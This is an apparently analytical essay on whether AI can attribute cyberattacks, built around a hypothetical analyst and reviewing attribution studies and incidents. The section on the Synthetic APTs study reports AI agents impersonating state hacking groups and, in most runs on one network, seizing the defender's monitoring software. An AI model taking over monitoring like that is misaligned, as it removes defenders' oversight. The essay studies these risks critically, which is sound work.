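| Pair compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The last two rows are in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average human-AI pair in the 2026 figures scored at about the 70th percentile of people working alone, but at about the 36th percentile of whichever party did better alone. So AI usually helped people, but on average the pair did worse than its better member would have done alone. In the newer studies, AI's lead over people was largest in decision tasks. Choosing between three suspects is such a task, so this finding gives some support to delegating it.

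In some experiments, though, the person did better than the AI, so the negative figure does not mean that AI alone beat the pairs. The researchers could tell which was better only by scoring both against known answers, which Lind's firm can't do for most of its cases. The 171 results also varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any one workplace. The numbers themselves are in some doubt, because AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

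In the newer data, pairs did better on both comparisons when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This suggests dividing the work rather than delegating all of it or routinely second-guessing the AI, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the pattern is only a correlation. If it holds in attribution, Lind should spend less time checking the assistant's answers and let it compare the loader with thousands of others while she phones the firm that filed the server under Salt Ferry.

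Business professors at New York University and Emory University found that beauty advertisements made entirely by AI did best in an online trial, raising clickthrough rates by 19% and doing better than advertisements that people made and AI then edited (Fortune, 2025). This is weaker support for leaving AI output unedited than it seems. Lind edits what AI has made, which is the reverse of the edited advertisements in the trial. Advertisers can also count clicks to find out within days whether they were right not to intervene.

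There is very little evidence about reviewers in security work. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of research, calls human oversight "the most proposed and least evaluated" part of responsible AI in this area. It cites one directly relevant test, in which ten expert reviewers judged adversarial threat reports to be genuine as often as they did authentic ones. Ten people are too few to show how often reviewers fail in general. Still, there is little evidence that an analyst's review makes a tool safe.

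Both sides can cite a false alarm from spring 2026. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe a report that circulated across the American military during the war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used a chatbot to assess the intelligence on the cargo, and US forces prepared to intercept and board the ship, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). Officials discovered the error shortly before the operation.

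An analyst was involved, and the false report still went out. But removing the analyst would not have corrected the chatbot's error, and it was people who found the mistake in time to stop the boarding. When a conclusion has such consequences, the case better supports adding a second reviewer than removing the analyst.

### What agencies have let machines write

The CIA's use of AI goes further than its assurances about "coworkers" might suggest. The agency produced its first AI-generated intelligence report in 2025, when it had more than 300 AI projects, according to Defense One. Ellis disclosed the report on 9 April 2026.

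Other outlets described the report more dramatically. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) opens by saying that AI created it "without human involvement", but later says it "may be" the first of its kind. The Decoder, relaying a Politico article, called the report fully autonomous. Defense One wrote only that the CIA used AI to generate it, which could also describe a report for which an officer chose the question, selected the sources and approved the text.

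These accounts of Ellis's remarks omit the report's subject, the model that wrote it, the material it drew on, who, if anyone, reviewed it, who read it and whether it was right. An intelligence report could be anything from a weekly summary of foreign semiconductor news to an assessment of who attacked a power station. Until the CIA says more, the episode shows that the agency is willing to experiment, but it reveals very little about whether a machine can be left to make judgements on its own.

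A case at NGA is better documented. The Cipher Brief states, without giving a source, that some AI-generated products reach senior policymakers "with minimal human involvement". The claim follows a mention of Whitworth and probably comes from a talk he gave in June 2025. Breaking Defense reported him saying in that talk that NGA now puts a standard label, "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), on such products. He said the label tells commanders, the defence secretary and the president that what they are looking at "has not been touched by human hands".

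The label also has a grid that shows which steps the machine performed. "Machine-generated" can mean that software analysed the image or that it only handled the distribution, and Whitworth did not say how many products fall into each category. These products are also not much like attributions. An analyst who doubts that an image shows six aircraft can count them, but nobody can identify an Ardenian officer just by looking at Varnholt's logs.

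### Sorting intrusions and accusing states

If the assistant wrongly files the Varnholt intrusion under Tin Lantern overnight, Lind's colleagues may spend time looking for the wrong tools before somebody moves the file. Suppose such a mistake wastes ten hours and the assistant makes it in one case out of five. Skipping the review then wastes two hours per case on average, while a full review takes twenty, so delegation is sensible even with a fairly poor tool. A public accusation justifies the full review, because twenty hours of reading is trivial compared with sanctions against the wrong country.

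Those who come closest to defending delegation mostly accept this distinction. Whitworth, who was content to send the president machine-made products, said that a human may need to double-check the model on matters such as targeting, warning and the safety of navigation. Public accusations are surely another matter where a human may need to do so.

Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025), in *Emergent Intelligence*, propose one of the more ambitious schemes. Grunspan is a retired CIA officer, and the other two are strategists at the agency. They would replace the traditional intelligence cycle, in which agencies collect, process, analyse and distribute information in turn, with teams of people and AI systems that do all four at once. At first the AI would automate routine tasks while officers verified its output. Later it would become a collaborator, and finally a "strategic partner" that monitors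 world events and, on its own, finds and exploits opportunities to influence adversaries. People would keep oversight and the final decisions, though it is hard to see how they could in the last phase if the software is already acting on its own.

*After the Intelligence Cycle* also proposes continuous analysis, and compares it to a trading desk where analysts keep adjusting their positions as prices move. Analysts would set the questions, judge the sources and decide how much weight to give each kind of event. A model would take in new data and update the probabilities. Customers could ask for the latest judgement at any time instead of waiting for a report. The practitioners insist that they do not use AI to replace human judgement.

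If Lind's firm used this system, a new report about the sale of the loader could arrive at 3 a.m. and lead the model to lower the probability of Tin Lantern from 65% to 50%. A Varnholt director in another time zone who then asked who was responsible would get the new figure while Lind was asleep. Lind chose the weights, but she would not have seen the report, so the customer would be relying on a conclusion the software had reached without her. That may be acceptable for a shipping company choosing which passwords to reset, and both figures might be reasonable. A ministry that used the same feed to prepare a public statement would be delegating much more than the designers intend.

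These proposals would delegate high-volume work whose mistakes people can undo and leave the most important decisions to a person. None would let a model publicly accuse a state. But an accusation can depend on earlier, smaller conclusions. Lind suspected Tin Lantern because her firm had attributed two earlier intrusions with the same loader to that group. If a model had attributed those two without review, its unchecked judgement would now be part of the evidence against Ardenia. A firm that delegates clustering could borrow NGA's idea by labelling every link that no person has examined, then have someone examine the links on which an accusation depends.

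### Scoring a model without the answers

Perhaps the most attractive promise of delegation is a track record. A firm could run its assistant on every past case and publish the results, which few analysts would volunteer to do. The trading-desk proposal in The Cipher Brief would record each judgement when someone makes it, forbid later revision, and grade it once the outcome is known, using methods such as the Brier score. For a single judgement this score is

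(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the judgement proves true and 0 if it proves false. Lower is better. An assistant that gives Tin Lantern 80% scores 0.04 if Tin Lantern did it and 0.64 if not. One that answers 50% every time scores 0.25 and has told nobody anything. The practitioners are careful to say that such records don't make anyone more accurate, only that they make accuracy measurable.

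Grading an assistant requires an outcome to compare its answers with, and in attribution that outcome is usually another analyst's opinion. Suppose a firm compares two assistants on 100 old cases, and the accepted labels are right in 90 of them, though nobody knows which 90. An assistant that always repeated the accepted label would score 100 but be right only 90 times, while a perfect assistant would score 90, so the firm would buy the worse one.

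The firm could test the assistant only on cases with well-established answers, such as those that ended in a detailed indictment, but there are too few of them. With 20 such cases, a well-calibrated assistant that said "80%" every time would usually be right in 13 to 19. An overconfident one that also said "80%" but was right 65% of the time would average 13. If the result was 13 or 14, the firm couldn't tell which assistant it had. The cases are also unrepresentative, since attackers who are indicted have often been careless, and a tool that identifies careless attackers may fail with careful ones.

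Defenders of delegation can partly repair the argument by scoring the assistant on something else. A firm could hire testers to stage intrusions in the style of known groups and see whether the assistant attributes them to those groups. It could also score the assistant's predictions. An assistant that puts an intrusion in Tin Lantern's cluster should be able to forecast which tools the intruder will use next or what sort of server they will rent, and the firm will often know within months whether the forecast was right. Kruus and colleagues similarly sort the questions that automated intelligence could answer by the kind of ground truth each involves.

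These tests suit clustering well but are much less useful for deciding who gave the orders, because Ardenian officers and criminals working for Ardenia might use the same tools and rent the same servers. A good record at predicting an intruder's behaviour would justify letting the assistant sort intrusions, but not letting it accuse a government.

Because few attributions are confirmed, Lind's accuracy is as hard to check as the assistant's. Her firm has no reason to think that she names attackers more accurately than the tool does, and a government that relies on either cannot show how often such accusations are right.

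## The case for not naming an attacker from behaviour alone

Perhaps neither Lind nor her assistant should name Tin Lantern if nobody can check whether they name attackers correctly. People who take this third position accept that Varnholt can use an intruder's techniques, tools and working hours to decide what to search for and anticipate what may happen next. But they don't think behaviour alone can safely identify the intruder, because somebody else may behave the same way, by imitation or coincidence. Governments could still rely on intercepts and informants, so the rule would mainly affect security firms, which do most of the naming. *Desafios e Complexidades da Atribuição Cibernética*, by Abreu and Gondim, cites research which found that companies alone made 65% of public attributions between 2015 and 2020.

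The strength of behavioural evidence depends largely on how common imitation is. Suppose Lind finds a set of habits that appears in 60% of Tin Lantern's intrusions and 5% of everyone else's. The habits are then 12 times as probable if Tin Lantern is responsible as if it isn't (a likelihood ratio of 12). Now suppose one in five of the other possible attackers imitates Tin Lantern well enough to show the habits as often as the group does. The habits would appear in 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5% = 16% of the others' intrusions, and the ratio would drop to less than 4, making the habits much weaker evidence that Tin Lantern was responsible. Imitation would also be most likely when a false accusation against Ardenia would do the most damage, because attackers would then have the most reason to pose as Tin Lantern.

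### The Olympic false flag

On 9 February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Ticket holders could not print their tickets, and reporters at the ceremony lost Wi-Fi. Cisco's threat-intelligence team, Talos, found that the malware's similarities to earlier attacks pointed to three countries.

| Resemblance | Pointed to | Complication |
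|---|---|---|
| A file name and the method of wiping files | Lazarus (North Korea) | Published reports had described both, so anyone could copy them |
| 18.5% of code shared with a password-stealing tool | APT3 (China) | That tool was based on Mimikatz, which anyone can download |
| A function for making encryption keys | APT10 (China) | The firm that spotted it, Intezer, knew of no other group using it |
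| Methods of spreading and of passing on stolen passwords | The NotPetya attack of 2017 (Russia) | The malware spread using legitimate Windows tools, which other attackers use too |

Cisco Talos declined to name a culprit and said the case should make people question attribution based purely on software. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* also reported that the code similarities had produced many leads but "no conclusive attribution".

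The most persuasive clue pointed to North Korea. Microsoft's programming tools write a hidden list, the Rich header, into most programs they build, recording which tools built the program and how many parts each contributed. Security Affairs quotes the Russian security firm Kaspersky as saying that its in-house similarity system found a 100% match between this "fingerprint" in Olympic Destroyer's wiper and known Lazarus malware, and no overlap with any other file. A tool allowed to name the attacker might well have blamed North Korea at that point. Kaspersky discovered the match on 13 February, but its analysts held back because it "seemed too good to be true".

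Kaspersky's researchers then compared the wiper's header with the program. The header listed tools from Visual Studio 6, but the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when Microsoft released that version. The program also began with code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. Somebody had copied the header from a Lazarus file. Kaspersky also found another version of the wiper, uploaded from France on the day of the attack. If its timestamp was accurate, the attackers built it less than two hours after they hit hotels in Pyeongchang. Its header looked genuine, and Kaspersky concluded that the attackers had probably forgotten to fake it in their hurry.

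Exposing the forgery did not reveal who had made it. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* still called accurate attribution an open question. It noted that the attackers had used a privacy service and a hosting company that Sofacy (also known as APT28) had used before. APT28 is a GRU unit, but American prosecutors later blamed a different GRU unit.

American intelligence officials were more certain. SiliconANGLE's *US intelligence officials point finger at Russia over Olympic hacking* (2018) reports that before the end of February, unnamed officials told the Washington Post that the GRU was responsible and had used North Korean internet addresses as cover. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Spies* (2018) reports that they also named the unit most likely to have done it. More than two years later, the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) publicly accused six members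 of Unit 74455 of a series of attacks, and two of them of developing parts of both Olympic Destroyer and NotPetya.

If the accusation in the indictment is correct, the resemblance to NotPetya was a true clue. Talos had that clue in February 2018 but could not tell it apart from the misleading ones.

The case only partly supports the third position, because careful technical work had exposed the forgery by March. But that work succeeded because the forgers made a mistake. If they had built the wiper with the old tools, the header would have matched the program.

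A false flag can also work without coding skill. Abreu and Gondim describe how attackers interrupted broadcasts on all eleven channels of the French network TV5Monde for about four hours in April 2015. The attackers posted Islamic State material and called themselves the CyberCaliphate. Extremists had killed 12 people at the newspaper Charlie Hebdo that January, so the story was easy to believe, and French officials initially accepted it. The deception lasted more than two months, until investigators found that the CyberCaliphate's website shared a block of internet addresses, a name server and a registrar with APT28's infrastructure. Abreu and Gondim point out that those details can be forged too. France did not publicly blame Russian military intelligence until April 2025.

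### Five groups played by one model

Whoever forged the Rich header had to know how analysts work. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents let people without that expertise impersonate a state-backed group. They had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 play five groups: APT28, APT29, APT41, Lazarus and Sandworm (APT44 in the paper). The instructions for each role came from the group's MITRE ATT&CK page.

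The agents attacked two practice networks, one modelled on a technology company and the other on a healthcare provider and a government agency. There were 20 experiments, one for each combination of five roles, two networks and two defender models. The AI defender got a 30-minute head start in each. The attackers won all ten experiments on the company network. On the other network, they rarely took over even one machine because barriers between its parts kept them out.

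On the company network, the agents got far enough to show a range of behaviour. The researchers listed the techniques the agents used and counted how many appeared in the official profile of the group each agent was playing.

| Role | Techniques observed | In that group's profile | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| Sandworm | 42 | 25 | 60% |
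| Lazarus | 38 | 21 | 55% |

Balassone and colleagues conclude that an analyst could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups. But they based the agents' prompts on the same profiles they used for scoring, so a high score mainly shows that the model followed its instructions. No analyst tried to attribute the runs. The main results also omit each agent's match rate against the other four profiles, which is needed because well-documented groups share many techniques. If the agent playing APT28, which matched its own profile 71% of the time, had also matched APT29's profile 70% of the time, its score would not help anyone choose between the two groups.

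The table also does not show how much of each profile the agents reproduced. The agents used only 4–34% of the documented techniques that were possible on these networks, and the researchers write that the agents' footprints "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles". No agent deployed custom malware, so the experiments did not test whether an agent could imitate malware like the Tin Lantern loader.

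The experiments offer better evidence that agents behave alike. In all 20, the agents began with the same scanning and password guessing, whatever group they were playing. In eight of the ten runs on the company network, they took over the defender's monitoring software, a technique that is not in any of the five profiles. If real groups adopt similar agents, analysts may no longer be able to tell them apart early in an attack. That would be less dangerous than successful impersonation, because an honest analyst would report that the attacker was unknown and nobody would be falsely accused. But all the attackers used the same model and agent framework, and others might behave differently.

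Seven of the 11 authors work for Alias Robotics, which built the agent framework and one of the defender models. Another works for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the practice networks. The paper lists no competing interests, but a company that develops such agents benefits when people think the agents are powerful.

### When groups behave alike anyway

Skilled groups may be hard to tell apart even if they neither use AI nor imitate each other. *ARCANE* (Weinberg, 2026) explored this by simulating defenders who plant documents that send a signal when a thief opens them. The signal reveals details such as the thief's internet address, time zone, language settings and tools. The ARCANE system turns all the signals from one campaign into a fingerprint of 24 numbers and compares it with those from earlier campaigns, giving more weight to recent ones. Combining evidence from many campaigns was meant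 to settle cases that a single campaign could not.

The simulation contained 96 campaigns by eight invented state-backed groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, two campaigns by the same group had an average similarity of 0.848, and two by different groups 0.802. With such a small gap, ARCANE picked the right group 30.7% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. A simpler method that did not accumulate evidence as ARCANE does was right 43.2% of the time, though the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. ARCANE's confidence stayed between about 0.15 and 0.20 throughout the 18 simulated months, far below the 0.85 that Weinberg required for a high-confidence attribution.

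The formula may be partly responsible for that low confidence. Each of the eight groups starts with a probability of 1/8, or 0.125. Suppose a campaign matches one group perfectly and the others not at all. ARCANE's formula gives the matching group

0.95 × 0.125 / (0.95 × 0.125 + 0.436 × 0.875) ≈ 0.24

and then rescales the eight probabilities so that they add up to 1, which brings this one down to about 0.21. A single update from an even start could therefore never get near 0.85, however distinctive the groups were.

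The accuracy figure does not have this problem, since ARCANE only has to rank the right group first. But it depends on how Weinberg simulated the groups' behaviour, which he based on published profiles of real attackers. Groups with similar simulated habits will be hard to tell apart. Making the groups more evasive, for example by having them fake their language settings more often, hardly changed the results. But no group tried to pass for a particular rival, so this did not test false flags.

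ARCANE's fingerprints also leave out the choice of victim and the malware's code. The simulation therefore gives analysts a reason to be wary of clues like the working hours and the Ardenian comment at Varnholt, but it provides little evidence about the loader. Weinberg suggests adding the victim's industry, more detailed timing and reused infrastructure to the fingerprints.

### What will the attacker do next?

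A company that has just found an intruder on its servers may not need to know who the attacker is. Saha and colleagues asked 15 practitioners, including malware analysts, incident responders and managers, why attribution matters to them. All had at least five years' experience, and each completed a screening survey and then an online interview of about an hour. Two researchers independently labelled the themes in the first transcripts until they agreed closely, and one of them labelled the rest.

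The researchers conclude that practitioners typically care more about an attacker's TTPs and motives than about who the attacker is, mainly for practical reasons. Eight participants said some attribution helps them understand and respond to a threat. One explained that linking a program to a known attacker suggests other traces to search for across the network. Seven said a victim's first concern is how far the intrusion has gone, not who is behind it. One of them, a research director, said clients just want a "warm, fuzzy feeling" that the attackers are out.

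Seven out of 15 is slightly less than half, so "typically" overstates the result a little. The true number could be higher because the interviewer did not ask everyone the same follow-up questions, and Saha and colleagues warn against generalising from such counts. Only two participants worked for governments, which have different reasons for wanting an attacker named.

It can also be difficult to separate what an attacker will do from who the attacker is. Four participants described cases in which knowing the attacker's country would change the response. One imagined defending a Ukrainian network and used the intruders' country to predict their behaviour, expecting that Russian intruders would wipe everything while Chinese ones might stay longer. If both were inside, the defender would want to stop the Russians first.

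Often, though, a link to earlier intrusions is enough. If the same intruder had come back after both of the earlier attacks that used the loader, Lind could write:

> The intruder's methods match those used in two earlier intrusions. In both, the intruder returned within a month using a second stolen password. We do not know who was responsible.

Varnholt could start resetting passwords that night without anyone accusing Ardenia. The forecast could still be wrong if Salt Ferry was copying Tin Lantern's methods, so a false flag can also mislead people who are only predicting the attacker's next move. But the mistake would waste some staff time, and Varnholt would probably discover it within weeks.

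Saha and colleagues recommend that researchers concentrate on tools that identify what attackers are likely to do, and judge those tools by how accurately they identify TTPs. Such tools would also be easier to test than ones that name culprits.

### When someone needs a name

The strongest reply to the third position is that governments cannot sanction a set of techniques. The EU sanctioned Unit 74455 for NotPetya in July 2020, according to the UK government. When the US Department of Justice announced its charges that October, the FBI's deputy director, David Bowdich, said the bureau could identify perpetrators "and then impose risks and consequences on them". Companies sometimes need a name too. One practitioner interviewed by Saha and colleagues cited Google, which withdrew from China after concluding that a Chinese group was hacking its servers.

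These consequences are meant to deter attackers, but it is hard to tell whether they do. If ESET was right about the wiper used in Poland in December 2025, the unit the United States charged in 2020 was still destroying data five years later. But nobody can count the attacks it or others decided against for fear of exposure. Naming the wrong attacker can weaken deterrence. Cisco Talos warned that a guilty state could deny an accusation by citing a private firm that had fallen for planted evidence.

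Governments can often identify an attacker from evidence other than behaviour. American officials identified the likely culprit in the Olympic attack within weeks, while private analysts were still sorting through contradictory code. Governments may also need to name only an individual rather than a state such as Russia. According to Abreu and Gondim, cyber sanctions under the EU's rules expressly do not attribute legal responsibility to a foreign state. The EU can therefore freeze an officer's assets without formally holding the officer's government responsible, though it still has to identify the officer.

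The third position would mainly harm victims whose governments cannot find out who attacked them, or know but prefer not to say. TV5Monde waited ten years for its government to name the attacker. If security firms also kept quiet, an attacker could escape public blame whenever an accusation was diplomatically inconvenient. But private firms are selective too. Abreu and Gondim cite research showing that these firms neglect attacks on civil society groups that cannot pay for their services, and argue that the firms rarely expose operations by Western governments.

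As a compromise, security firms could publish the behaviour and the links to earlier intrusions, but name an organisation or state only when they also have evidence other than behaviour. Under that rule, Lind could tell Varnholt that the loader matched two earlier cases, but she would need a payment record, an informant or similar evidence before mentioning Ardenia.

### Records that AI use leaves behind

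Attackers who use AI may give investigators some of that evidence. Cisco Talos has recovered prompt logs, which record what attackers typed into a model. Investigators could use a log to learn an attacker's language, other targets and plans that came to nothing, or to expose a false flag. In *Synthetic APTs*, each agent's instructions described the group it was meant to imitate, so an investigator who found them would know that the resemblance was deliberate.

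The company that runs the model may also know who opened the account, how they paid, where they logged in from and what else they asked for. Balassone and colleagues cite a Google report of at least five malware families that use language models to write or disguise code during an attack. If such malware relies on a model hosted by a company, every request passes through that company's systems. Although security firms could never intercept a general's phone calls, they might be able to get help from a model provider.

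The Olympic investigation shows that account records can be useful but may not identify the attacker. Kaspersky traced one of the attackers' servers from Argentina to a reseller in Bulgaria, which provided the buyer's name, email address and date of purchase, October 2017, four months before the opening ceremony. But the name may have been false, and the Norwegian internet address on the account may have belonged to a privacy service. An attacker can also open an AI account under an alias or use a stolen one.

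An attacker can avoid the provider by downloading an open-weight model, which its developer has released for anyone to run, and using it on a private machine. Investigators would then have to find the machine or a log that the attacker left behind. An impostor could fake such a log in a few minutes by writing a page of prompts in Ardenian and leaving it on one of Varnholt's servers. Inserting a false payment into a provider's records would be much harder.

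## How often language models name the right attacker, and how well they know it

Rules against naming attackers from behaviour make more sense if the names are often wrong. In published tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o named the right attacker in 63% of cases and the newer GPT-5 in 89%. The two figures are hard to compare because GPT-5 could choose from a list of candidates, which is easier than naming an attacker from scratch. In a few studies that critics of these models cite, the models only had to find a name that a report's author had already written down, not infer one.

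### How AURA names an attacker

*AURA* (Rani and Shukla, 2025) describes one of the more complete systems for identifying an attacker from evidence. The name stands for Attribution Using Retrieval-Augmented Agents. Each agent is a language model with its own instructions, and the agents pass their work to one another.

Suppose Lind gave AURA the Varnholt evidence. One model would first turn her notes into a structured file of techniques, indicators of compromise, malware, tools and dates. An agent would then rewrite her question so it made sense on its own, for example by replacing "this group" with the name of the group she had asked about earlier.

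Next, AURA would search a library of 2,199 threat reports by firms such as Google, CrowdStrike and Kaspersky. Rani and Shukla cut these reports into short, overlapping passages and converted each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. AURA does the same with the question and ranks the passages by

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

where q is the vector for the question and p is the vector for a passage. If vectors had only two numbers, a question at (3, 4) would have a similarity of 1 to a passage at (6, 8), which points in the same direction, and 0 to a passage at (4, −3). A passage about a loader with an unusual unscrambling routine would probably rank high for Lind. The remark on page 31 might not, because a forum advertisement doesn't read much like a description of an intrusion, even though it could change her conclusion.

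Another agent checks whether the passages are relevant to the attribution. If they aren't, AURA searches the web. The last agent receives the question, the extracted facts and the passages, then names the most probable attacker and writes a justification.

AURA can only attribute an attack to a known group, so it couldn't identify criminals who had bought the loader unless somebody had already given them a name. In Rani and Shukla's equations, the chosen attacker is one of the inputs to the justification, so AURA chooses the attacker before it generates the justification. It doesn't output a confidence level or the weight it gave each piece of evidence, though Rani and Shukla suggest that later versions might.

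### The test on thirty reports

Rani and Shukla kept 30 reports out of the library for testing. They chose reports that postdated the models' training data, so that the models could not remember the answers, and switched off the web search for a similar reason. GPT-4o extracted the evidence from each report and ran all the agents except the last. They compared four models for the last agent, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at naming groups.

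| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Right group ranked first | 63% (19 of 30) | 53% (16) |
| Right group ranked first or second | 73% (22) | 67% (20) |
| Right country ranked first | 87% (26) | 83% (25) |
| Right country ranked first or second | 93% (28) | 100% (30) |

ATT&CK lists more than 150 groups, so random guessing would almost never find the right one. AURA clearly drew useful information from the evidence, but its accuracy in practice is much harder to estimate.

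The test was small, with only 30 reports. GPT-4o got 19 right, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 45–78%, so its accuracy on a much larger set of similar reports could be below half or above three-quarters. It beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by three reports, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The scoring was also generous, because AURA had three attempts at each report and got credit if any of them was right. In each of the 19 successful cases, between one and three attempts named the right group, so the average accuracy of a single attempt could have been anywhere from 21% (19 of 90 attempts) to 63% (57 of 90). If Lind ran AURA three times and got three different names, she would have no answer key to check them against.

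The source of the evidence matters even more than the sample size, because the evidence came from finished reports written by people who already knew whom they would blame.

One test case was a phishing campaign against Indian targets. The extracted evidence included Crimson RAT, a remote-access program that Rani and Shukla call a hallmark of the group APT36, and AURA named APT36. But someone had to examine the program and recognise it as Crimson RAT before a report could name it. At Varnholt, Lind had only an unfamiliar loader. A fairer test would remove the programs' names and keep descriptions of what they do.

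The scores for countries also need a comparison, because a few countries account for much of the reporting on state-backed groups. If 40% of the test reports had concerned China and 30% North Korea, a program that always answered "China, then North Korea" would have had the right country in its top two 70% of the time. Rani and Shukla do not report how well such a program would have done. Still, if naming the right group always meant naming the right country, seven of the 11 wrong groups GPT-4o named came from the right country. Confusing two Ardenian groups could lead Varnholt to look for the wrong tools, but it would not lead anyone to accuse Torvia.

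### Two wrong answers with good reasons

Rani and Shukla publish two of AURA's mistakes along with its justifications. In the first, the evidence came from a Trend Micro report on APT28, but AURA ranked APT29 first and APT28 second. Both groups have links to Russia. AURA's justification for APT29 was that the group targets governments, armed forces and energy companies, logs in with valid accounts, sends sophisticated phishing messages and operates in Europe and North America. It gave much the same reasons for APT28 and added brute force, which means guessing passwords in bulk. Trend Micro's report has "brute force" in its title, but the justification contains no discussion of whether that should have put APT28 ahead.

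In the second case, the evidence came from a report on Lazarus by the security firm Zscaler, but AURA named Kimsuky, another North Korean group. Its stated reasons were the South Korean targets, spear phishing and email domains resembling those of Naver, a popular South Korean provider. Its answer also included the caveat that Lazarus had a history of attacking South Korea with similar techniques.

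Most of these statements could be true without helping an analyst choose between groups. If Lazarus and Kimsuky are equally likely to attack South Korea, a South Korean target doesn't favor either group over the other. A useful justification would show which evidence is more probable if one group was responsible than if the other was, and roughly by how much.

Rani and Shukla see the two cases as signs of robustness because the right group came second. That is reasonable if an analyst reads both names and keeps investigating, but a correct second name doesn't help if the tool makes the decision, because only the first name would be reported. In eight of the 30 cases, GPT-4o named the right group neither first nor second.

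The tests of the justifications would not have caught these mistakes. Rani and Shukla asked GPT-4o to mark each justification out of 10, and the averages were 7.03 for clarity, 8.6 for informativeness, 8.73 for coherence and 8.87 for fluency. GPT-4o saw only the justification, without the evidence or the right answer, so it could not check whether the intruder had really used the techniques mentioned. Four automatic measures, including reading difficulty and variety of vocabulary, did not use the evidence either. Rani and Shukla call the justifications "expert-aligned" but report no marks from human experts. They could have tested whether the marks depended on naming the right attacker by swapping the two groups' names in each justification and checking whether the marks changed.

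### Copying a name is not inferring one

When Lind asks an assistant who was behind an old intrusion, the assistant can often find the answer in the report. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested this easier task by asking GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 to extract four kinds of fact from 350 reports about attacks between 2008 and 2020. The reports averaged 3,009 words, whereas several earlier studies had used single sentences or paragraphs.

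| Fact to extract | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the group | 0.87–0.89 | 0.87–0.89 |
| Campaign (group and starting date) | 0.72–0.77 | 0.72–0.77 |
| Software vulnerabilities exploited | 0.67–0.72 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Way in, such as a phishing link | 0.53–0.68 | 0.74–0.83 |

Precision is the share of a model's answers that were right, and recall is the share of the right answers that it found. The paper's headline precision of 0.76 is about the average over the four rows for the two better models, so it is not a score for attribution. The models did better on group names, but they still got more than one in ten wrong when they only had to find the name in the text. Mezzi and colleagues explain that real reports often mention other groups that have used the same methods, and a model can pick the wrong one.

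They blame long reports for the poor results, and their example of a model doing worse on a full report than on one paragraph supports this. The comparison with earlier studies is weaker evidence because those studies used different data and tasks, and the precision they reported on short texts, 0.83–0.89, was about the same as the new figures for group names.

Neither giving the models examples nor training them further helped them find group names, and after the training, precision fell to between 0.68 and 0.80. Training did make Gemini much better at identifying how attackers got in, but a firm can't assume that a model trained on the firm's reports will improve at every task.

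In a separate test, the models had to recall a group's country from its name and description, and they were right 70–78% of the time. This also differs from inferring a country from an intrusion, but an assistant that names the right group but the wrong country would still mislead Varnholt.

*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested more of an analyst's routine. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, based the test on professional analysts' daily work. They tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and two models with extra training on security data. The models had to decide which of 488 articles deserved attention, find related material, extract indicators and techniques, and write about the attacker and the cause of the incident.

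The models rarely missed an article that the analysts had accepted, but the analysts had rejected 60–73% of the articles the models accepted. The models were fairly good at extracting indicators, with precision between 0.69 and 0.88. One mistake was to report the identifier of a software update as the hash of a malicious file. The two are easy to confuse because both are long strings of letters and digits.

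Techniques were much harder to identify. GPT-4o had a precision of 0.28 and a recall of 0.23 when it assigned ATT&CK codes. For an article in which experts had found ten techniques, it would typically return about eight codes, two of them correct. Some of the other codes may have been defensible, since experts can disagree about them. GPT-4o also extracted the techniques for AURA, and if it did as badly there, AURA's correct answers probably depended more on malware names and targets than on the attackers' techniques.

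Chen and colleagues had a model score the written passages out of five against the source article. After two rounds of corrections, it agreed with human experts more than 95% of the time. GPT-4o's descriptions of attackers scored 1.5 for accuracy and o3-mini's scored 3.7. Their accounts of how the incident happened scored higher, at 3.5 and 4.6. The attacker descriptions also received a score for "attribution", but it measures whether the text credits its source. None of these tasks required a model to identify an unknown attacker from evidence.

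The team's own tool, Threat Research Agent, adds web searches, checks against outside databases and feedback from experts. The paper claims that it raised the precision of indicators by 26 percentage points, but the detailed results show gains of only two to five points. The tool was more impressive in one case involving hijacked internet routers. It reported that many of the routers had come with an administrator account and a blank password, which an expert reviewer admitted missing after reading several articles. An assistant at Varnholt could also find the remark on page 31 that Lind had missed.

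### Why models pick the wrong group

In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried to explain such errors by testing 15 models, including GPT-5, on tasks from reading logs to recommending repairs. They sorted the failures into three types, and one case can count under several. The percentages below are for general-purpose models over the whole test set.

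| Type of failure | Share | How it could happen at Varnholt |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation: treating a coincidence as evidence | 20% | The model ties the loader to Tin Lantern although others could have bought it |
| Contradictory knowledge: mishandling sources that disagree | 36% | Two firms file the same server under different groups |
| Constrained generalisation: failing on unfamiliar threats | 34% | The attacker is new, and the model picks the nearest known group |

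These shares are rough and cover much more than attribution. The researchers found many of the failures by measuring how closely an answer's wording matched a reference text, and checked fewer than 1.5% of the cases by hand at that stage. Four language models then did most of the sorting.

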